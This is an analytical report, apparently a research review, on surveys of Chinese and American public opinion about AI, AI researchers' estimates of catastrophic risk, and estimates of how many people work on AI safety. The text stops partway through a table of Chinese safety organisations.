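In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 63% of Chinese respondents said that AI regulation is required, compared with 70% across all 47 countries. Opinions of existing rules differed more. In China, 69% believed that current safeguards are sufficient, while only 43% across all countries considered current laws adequate. At least 32% of the Chinese sample must have held both views, so many people who said regulation is required were probably approving of what the government already does. Demand for new rules is stronger on specific harms, with 86% wanting laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.

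The students' 85% may also overstate their support for regulating AI in particular, because agreeing that the government should regulate something is a safe answer in China, whatever the subject. To find out how much of the support is about AI, a researcher would need to ask the same students whether the government should regulate something unrelated to AI. Still, low concern about AI's overall effect doesn't imply opposition to rules.

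### Who is missing from the samples

Online panels in China overrepresent young, urban and educated people, who tend to like AI. The CASS surveys covered only internet users in cities, and the student survey covered an elite. None of these surveys included farmers who are rarely online.

This almost certainly exaggerates Chinese optimism, but it can't produce the whole gap. Suppose that Edelman's sample represents only two-thirds of Chinese adults, and that the missing third trust AI no more than Americans do. Trust among all Chinese adults would then be

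(2/3 × 87%) + (1/3 × 32%) ≈ 69%

which is still more than twice the American figure. To bring China down to 32%, the sample would have to represent no more than 37% of adults, and nobody else in the country could trust AI at all.

Stanford HAI notes that differences between countries in the Melbourne and KPMG data also persist after the researchers control for age and education. Such controls compare Chinese graduates with American graduates and young Chinese with young Americans. Like weighting, they can't correct for differences between villagers who join an online panel and their neighbours who don't.

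### Agreeable answers

Chinese respondents may be more likely than Americans to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, and several results are consistent with this. When Edelman asked whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted scientists, 88% friends and family, 87% "someone like me" and 83% chief executives. Americans' answers varied much more, with 71% trusting friends and family and 27% trusting chief executives. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 58% of Chinese respondents were concerned that AI-generated content or bots are manipulating elections, although China holds no competitive national elections. They may have been thinking of other countries, but some probably agreed without much thought.

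Edelman's questions about job cuts and being left behind also provide a partial check, because people had to choose between two opposite statements. Without an "agree" option, a habit of agreeing can't affect the answers. The gaps on those questions were 31 and 26 points, roughly half the gap on trust. In China, 39% thought business leaders aren't fully honest with employees about job cuts, though 83% trusted chief executives to tell the truth about AI. At least 22% must have given both answers. The two can be consistent, since an executive may describe the technology accurately and keep quiet about job cuts, but the high trust scores evidently don't rule out suspicion.

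So a tendency to agree with statements may account for a good part of the 55-point gap on trust. How much is uncertain, because the choice questions also covered different subjects. A proper test would split a sample at random and ask both halves the same question about AI, giving one half a statement to agree or disagree with and the other a choice of answers.

The Ipsos data limit how much the habit can explain. People who agree with everything would agree both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous. China is among the most excited countries in the survey, yet fewer than half of its respondents said they were nervous. If 20% of the Chinese sample agreed with every statement, removing them would lower the share who see more benefits than drawbacks only from 87% to

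(87 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) ≈ 84%

Even if 40% of the sample agreed out of habit, the figure among everyone else would be 78%. The students were also willing to disagree. For example, 61% rejected the claim that AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Preference falsification means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because the private view seems risky or unwelcome. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, so people who dislike AI might hesitate to say so in a survey. An ordinary survey can't detect this, because people who hide their views give the same answers as people who sincerely hold the approved ones.

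A list experiment can get around the problem by letting researchers estimate how common an opinion is among respondents without learning which of them hold it. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. A researcher divides 3,000 people at random into three groups of 1,000.
2. People in one group see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I drink tea every day". They report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average is 1.90.
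3. People in another group see the same four statements plus "I think AI will do more harm than good". Their average is 2.25.
4. Chance decided who saw which list, so the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.35 must come from the added statement, which means that about 35% of people think AI will do more harm than good.
5. The researcher asks the remaining group directly, and only 15% say so. The estimate of concealment is therefore 35 − 15 = 20 percentage points.

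Someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they agree with the sensitive statement, because they could agree with any three of the five. Anyone who agrees with all five loses this protection, so researchers choose a set of harmless statements that few people would accept in full.

Privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin on the 35% is

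1.96 × √(1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.088

or 8.8 percentage points, against about 2.2 for the direct question. The concealed share could be anywhere from about 11 to 29 points. Getting the margin on the list estimate down to 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each of the two list groups.

Political scientists have used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese government. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, tested four common survey questions on a web sample and found that direct questioning overstated support by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper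 limit, because some people may not trust list experiments either.

Carelessness could produce some of the same effect. Counting statements takes more effort than saying yes or no, so more people may pick a number at random. Random answers average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, which affects the estimate as if half of the people giving them were supporters. If true support were 95% and 30% of people answered the lists at random but the direct question truthfully, the experiment would show about 82% support, even though nobody had hidden their views.

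None of the surveys of Chinese opinion on AI described above used a list experiment. If concealment of this size had inflated Edelman's 87% by 25 points, trust in AI in China would be 62%, still nearly double the American 32%. A correction of 40 points, the largest that the results of Carter, Carter and Schick suggest, would leave 47%. The same correction would also lower the Ipsos figure to about 47%, almost eliminating the difference from the United States. Preference falsification could therefore in principle explain nearly all of the gap on benefits and drawbacks, but not the gap on trust.

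A correction that large is unlikely for AI, because criticising a technology is much less dangerous than criticising the Party. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes. When the students ranked AI's risks, they put surveillance first more often than anything else, even though the Chinese state is a leading user of surveillance. Yang and Zhang, who work in the CASS system, were able to publish a finding that worry had risen and to urge the state to pay attention to it. Prominent Chinese scientists have also warned about AI's dangers in public.

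Chinese officials publicise some of the harms of AI. In May 2023, police announced that fraudsters had used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a businessman in ten minutes. In the CASS survey two months later, 49.4% of respondents had followed news about AI fraud, more than had followed any other recent AI story. It is therefore safe for respondents to say they worry about fraud, but it may not be safe to say they worry that the government's own plans for AI are a mistake. Pollsters have largely avoided asking about that. Edelman, for example, didn't ask Chinese respondents about their political leaning or whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

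*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), an experiment from April, may help show how much the worry people report depends on who voiced it first. Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults from an online panel a mock post from Weibo, a social network, that described a risk of AI. The post's supposed source was an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Participants viewed the post for 40 seconds, then reported how much they feared and trusted AI. Zhang released the raw data in June without a summary of the results. If a government warning made people more afraid than an identical one from a company, they might be taking it as permission to worry, or they might just find the government more credible. With six sources and two types of risk, each condition has only about 53 people, so the experiment can detect only fairly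 large differences.

### Growth, use and the "last bus"

Chinese people may also like AI because they have benefited from earlier technology. Qian points out that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, and that people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Edelman found that 60% of Chinese employees use AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37% of American employees. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 82% of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI.

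If growth makes people optimistic, other developing countries should resemble China, and to a large extent they do. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. China's figure is 68%, which is 11 points above the emerging average and 29 above the advanced one. Two exceptions to the pattern are Singapore, which is rich but among the more hopeful countries about AI and jobs, and India, which is growing quickly but had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country in the 2025 Ipsos survey.

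Experience of AI is also hard to separate from attitudes towards it. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, Edelman found that trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people whom generative AI had helped understand complex ideas than among those for whom it had made no difference. Finding AI useful may lead people to trust it, but people who trust AI are also more likely to use it and to notice when it helps.

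Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine but argues that much of it is fear. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in China's state sector. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and people who couldn't find new work got much of the blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they expect ruin if they miss it. Qian sees it in the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in the crowds who queued in 2026 to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

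On this view, surveys record fear as optimism. Someone who believes that AI is unavoidable and that only people who use it will keep their jobs can sincerely agree that it is beneficial and that they trust and accept it. Qian's objection to the wording is a good one, and it applies to most of the figures in this section. The CASS finding that more people felt anxious about not keeping up also supports her view, particularly since the anxiety was greatest among older and less educated people, who have the most to lose.

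Edelman's question about being left behind is evidence against Qian's claim that fear drives Chinese enthusiasm for AI. If she were right, we would expect many Chinese respondents to choose the statement that AI will leave people like them behind. Only 36% of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents did, compared with 47% of the richest quarter of Americans. Qian could reply that Edelman measured what people expect, not what they fear. A clerk who studies AI every evening because she is afraid of losing her job may well expect to keep it.

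The fear is also common outside China. Across all 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Indonesians are about as excited about AI as Chinese respondents, though they didn't live through the Chinese layoffs. If the layoffs themselves had shaped opinion, people old enough to remember them should answer differently from younger people, but Edelman found almost the same trust in AI among Chinese adults under 35 (88%) and over 55 (86%). Qian says the mentality has since spread to every class and region. That may be true, but the theory is then harder to test, because it no longer predicts any difference between groups.

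A regional comparison would still be informative. The layoffs were heaviest in the north-east, while the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich in the same years. If Qian is right about where the attitude began, north-easterners should report more anxiety than equally enthusiastic southerners of similar age and income. CASS already samples 20 cities across the country, and its researchers could check this by adding two or three questions about why people use AI.

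## What AI researchers think, and how they differ from the public

American AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the American public, but both groups worry more about too little regulation than too much. The best comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year.

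To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, looked up email addresses for those living in the United States, and asked them to confirm that they worked on AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so not all of the experts build AI systems.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
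| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

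AI experts are about as worried as the public about misinformation and bias, so their optimism doesn't come from indifference to harm. They differ from the public mainly on jobs and on whether AI will benefit them personally. Experts have reason to expect a benefit because they work in the field, and people who thought AI was harmful may have chosen other careers. The survey therefore can't show that learning about AI makes people optimistic.

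A little of the gap arises because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would fall from 56% to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's. Experts' views also varied by employer, with six in ten of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector.

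The public generally expects less AI progress than experts do, so its greater worry doesn't come from expecting more powerful AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel that compares the two groups' predictions, the public expected less progress in 71% of them, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. For example, experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10%.

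### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It emails everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI venues. It used two venues at first and has used six since 2023. Among other things, it asks researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

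| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | About 2060 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 | About 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

The 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, asked instead about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction.

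The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. People answer in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% until half of the respondents say 10% or more, then jump. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across three versions of the question, so it rose by at most about 13 points. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 22 points and about 700 people answered the later version, the 95% margin of error on that rise is about 2 points, so chance could explain nearly all of it.

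Researchers also disagree sharply with one another. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Pew's finding that experts are optimistic is therefore compatible with a median estimate of 10%.

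The exact numbers are unreliable because they change with the wording of the question. In 2023, the median probability was 10% when the question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% when it covered every cause, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Dates vary even more. In 2024, researchers gave a median of 2042 when asked when machines could do every task, but 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation.

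Some respondents may also type "5%" when they mean a tiny probability. When Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of rare events and had them answer in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. This is a fair answer for the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking gets closer to what people believe.

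### Support for safety research

The share of researchers who want society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. DailyAI gives about 70% for 2023. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a separate survey found 68% in 2019, so most of the rise seems to have come by then.

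Demand for safety research may have kept growing even though the share of researchers who want it prioritized more has stayed flat since then. Respondents say whether safety should have more priority than it has at the time of the survey. If safety research has grown between surveys, the 70% who want more now are asking for a higher level than earlier respondents were.

But respondents can support more safety research without giving anything up. The 2019 survey described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. Researchers no longer agree when a question involves a sacrifice. Asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, although support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

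### What the people who didn't answer could change

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If a share *p* of respondents hold some view and the response rate is *r*, the share of everyone invited who hold it lies between

*r* × *p*  and  *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit applies if none of the people who didn't answer hold the view, and the upper limit applies if all of them do. With a response rate of *r* = 0.15 and a share of respondents holding the view of *p* = 0.5, the range is 7.5% to 92.5%. In 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. At a 10% response rate, a view held by half of respondents could be held by anywhere from 5% to 95% of those invited. A bigger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range.

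Those limits assume that silence follows opinion perfectly, which it surely doesn't. Suppose instead that people who hold a view are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. The true share is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

If half of respondents hold a view, the estimated share among everyone invited to take the survey is 40% if people who hold it were 1.5 times as likely to respond as those who don't, and 25% if they were three times as likely. In another forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant called a threefold effect implausible because the largest differences in response between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were only about 1.5 to 1.

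Selection bias can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience that had come to Harvard to hear about existential risk from AI, using a close copy of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The audience members weren't AI researchers and answered later, so selection may not explain the whole difference, but the possibility is an obvious reason not to mention extinction in a survey invitation.

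AI Impacts describes its topic as "the future of AI progress" and pays respondents, $50 in many cases. It also ran several checks for bias, mostly on the 2023 survey:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction.
- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.
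- Women were only 66% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up about a tenth of the researchers, so the effect on the totals is small.
- In 2022, Grace varied the logos on the invitation, including that of a well-known AI safety institute, and saw no consistent effect on the response rate. She doesn't regard this as a careful experiment.

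The second check is the most persuasive, because it removes the people with the clearest motive to take part. It would miss researchers who find the subject silly, have therefore thought little about it, and delete the email when they recognise the sender. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned disliking what such research leads to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may be biased towards alarm. A modest bias is plausible on the evidence so far, but not one so large that an unbiased survey would have found a median near zero instead of 5%.

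Such surveys also have biases in other directions. AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Grace suggests paying some invited researchers much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra people who answer differ from the rest, which would be more useful than collecting another thousand responses at the usual payment.

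### Which dangers researchers put first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question, according to Portfolio. This result is closer to a measure of what is on researchers' minds than of what they believe. The response rate was 4%, so the true share could in principle be almost anything. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, also points out that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys and doesn't seem to have measured non-response bias.

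The AI Impacts respondents rank the dangers similarly when given a list. In 2024, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. Deepfakes also topped YouGov's list of the American public's worries.

Researchers who think concern about extinction is misplaced tend to object either to the forecast or to the priority given to the risk. Those who object to the forecast argue that AI won't suddenly accelerate its own development. In 2016, half of the respondents thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews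 with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, of whom 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewers picked prominent people, and the academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. Those who object to the priority share the ethics camp's complaint that present harms are neglected, which also came up among the few people who told AI Impacts why they had declined to take part.

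Unfamiliarity with the subject does not seem to explain much of these doubts. Researchers in the 2019 survey rated their own familiarity with AI safety as moderate on average, and in 2023 only about 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But those who had thought about the subject a lot gave estimates of the risk that were similar or only somewhat higher. Worry could also lead people to take an interest in the subject, so even this small difference may overstate how much studying the arguments raises their estimates.

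Definitions of catastrophe vary too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if things carry on as usual, 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack or a financial crash could cost that much without threatening humanity.

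### Researchers in Asia and North America

In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. In the 2023 survey, respondents from Asia again expected this sooner, and they also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, so the overall estimate of risk would have been slightly higher if more of them had taken part.

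People who are more afraid of a catastrophe aren't necessarily more enthusiastic about research to prevent it. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which also uses AI Impacts data, found that researchers educated in North America were more sympathetic to research on preventing misaligned AI. The two results may come from different rounds of the survey, so they don't strictly conflict.

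None of these breakdowns describes researchers who work in China. AI Impacts groups respondents by where they did their undergraduate degree, so its Asia group would include both a Tsinghua graduate at a Californian company and a professor who studied and works in Delhi. The students at Peking and Tsinghua universities who ranked misaligned AI last among causes of extinction were in China, but they were not established AI researchers. A useful survey would group authors by current employer and be sent in Chinese to those in China. It would also have to allow for preference falsification, in which people misstate their views because of social pressure.

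### Letters, interviews and the alarm of 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had over 1,100 signatories from AI companies when it appeared in July 2026. This is good evidence that the pace of AI development had become a serious issue inside the companies, since people don't lightly sign a public letter about their employer's business. But we can't infer from it what share of staff agree. A letter resembles a survey in which everyone who replies says yes, so *p* is 1 and the range above runs from *r* to 100%. If 50,000 people could have signed, for instance, 1,100 signatures would put support between 2.2% and 100%. Some who agree will have kept quiet for fear of their managers, others never saw the letter, and people who disagreed had no way to record that on it.

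Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

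Warnings from the safety community grew more urgent in the autumn. On 5 November, the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that the people raising these concerns belong to a small circle whose premises other experts dispute.

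The only recent figures for a wider group come from a small online poll of 103 authors of AI papers, which the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same poll, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so support for a slower pace may have risen considerably since December 2024, when it was 34%, or may not have changed. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad.

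## How many people work on AI safety and ethics

About seven in ten AI researchers want society to prioritize safety research more. The most widely quoted count of people working on AI safety is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025. Counts with looser definitions reach several thousand, and nobody has counted the people who work on AI ethics.

The estimate of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese, who posts his estimates on online forums where safety researchers discuss their field. In 2022 he estimated the equivalent of 300 people working full-time on technical safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), raises those figures to about 600 and 500.

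### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed organisations he found through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he used the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate how many people worked on safety full time. He calls each estimate an "intuitive guess", and he added them up to get the total.

The technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations that closed in 2024. The figure of 645 probably dates from before McAleese removed a duplicate entry that a reader had spotted. He gives 500 FTEs for non-technical work, but the rows add up to 489. The combined total is therefore 1,093, 1,118 or 1,134, depending on the technical figure. About 135 of these people work for government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

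These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. Six organisations account for 210 of the 604 active technical FTEs, so a few bad guesses about large employers could change the total more than dozens about small ones.

### Disputed entries

McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs and Google DeepMind has 30. Readers thought both numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, that his numbers might be too low, and that he would miss staff who work on safety only some of the time.

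A later count of company staff gave much higher numbers. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for the count after the leading AI companies declined to say how many people they employ on safety. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of her column (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*; reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). That is at most 3.4% of the workforce.

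Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure. McAleese's figure for all four companies is 105 FTEs, including 20 in governance and none at xAI. Replacing his 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,093 to 1,361.

But Glass.ai used a broader definition of safety work. It included security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low. Anthropic said that its safety work is spread across all its key teams. That may be true, and it would make the staff hard to identify from outside, but a company that wanted to look safer than it is could make the same claim. The companies could resolve the dispute by publishing their own figures and definitions,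 but they again declined to give Olson any numbers.

McAleese's list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told him it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI, while the rest covered a wide range of ethics, governance and humanities topics.

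### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical data for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year. At that rate the number of technical FTEs doubles every

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years

McAleese estimated staffing in past years by assuming that every organisation had always had its 2025 staff. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's data implied about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

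Comparing his two estimates avoids this problem, but he knew of more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* covers a longer period and reports growth of 3,000%, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. That is a 31-fold increase, or about 54% a year over eight years.

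| What is compared | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, 2022–2025, assuming constant staff | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical FTEs, 2010–2025, fitted curve | – | – | 21% |
| Technical FTEs, 2022 estimate and 2025 list | 300 | 604 | 26% |
| All FTEs, 2022 and 2025 estimates | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| All full-time workers, 2017–2025, from 80,000 Hours | A few dozen | Over 1,000 | 54% |

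For technical work since 2022, the true rate is probably between 16% and 26%. The lower figure leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022, and the higher one counts organisations as new when McAleese had only overlooked them.

His estimate of the number of people doing non-technical work rose fivefold in three years, but much of the increase comes from a looser definition. In 2022 he counted only work meant to reduce existential risk, and he lowered his figure for the Leverhulme Centre to 4 researchers after readers objected. In 2025 he counted 25 there. He also reports non-technical growth of about 30% a year, based on a straight-line model. That model adds the same number of people every year, so percentage growth falls as the field grows, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

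McAleese also cites growth in the number of researchers on Google Scholar who describe their field as "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the 300 may have been doing the same work in 2022 under another name.

Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises his estimates for past years upward. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 data showed more than 100. The reader suggested that he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the current count may be 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 604. McAleese agreed that the new list covers more organisations, but he had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, which gives much lower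 figures for early years than assuming constant staff does. The reader's correction is probably too large, because the change in method explains part of the revision.

One participant in the same discussion estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year. If that is right and the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers falls by 7–14% a year.

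### Why some estimates run to several thousand

80,000 Hours estimated in an early 2026 article that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Its list includes AI systems that escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, new weapons, and mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives a similar number and adds that not all of these people focus on AI that seeks power for itself. Neither article shows the basis for its estimate.

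This doesn't contradict McAleese's 1,100, because he counted only organisations he recognised as working on safety, which leaves out many academics.

The difference that academics make is visible in an older estimate with a published method. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. He averaged estimates based on three sources:

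| Source | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 | 151 |
| A method by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One very high estimate raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400.

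Leech's technical estimate is 2.2 times McAleese's, apparently mostly because it includes academics outside safety organisations. If the same ratio held in 2025, there would be about 1,300 technical FTEs and about 1,800 in total. That is closer to "a few thousand", but reaching that figure would require a broader definition.

Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. Including them would have brought the total to about 1,200 in January 2023, more than McAleese found in the whole field in 2025. The estimate of 800 is nearly useless because its 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, but the comparison shows that a change of definition can easily hide several years of growth.

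He spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work wouldn't change anybody's decision, since the field was tiny whether it had 300 people or 400. That is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but an error of a third matters a great deal when comparing countries or measuring growth.

By spring 2026 there was still no reliable public estimate for that year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says that it commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, but that these are still unpublished. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands.

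The number may be changing quickly. Organizers of research fellowships, which train newcomers to AI safety, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the field. Many fellowships last only a few months, so someone who finishes one and then leaves the field adds little to the year's FTEs. But if a fifth of the fellows found full-time safety jobs, the field would gain 400 to 500 people, roughly 40% of his total.

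### Five organisations in China

McAleese lists five Chinese organisations with 45 FTEs between them:

| Organisation | Type of work | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
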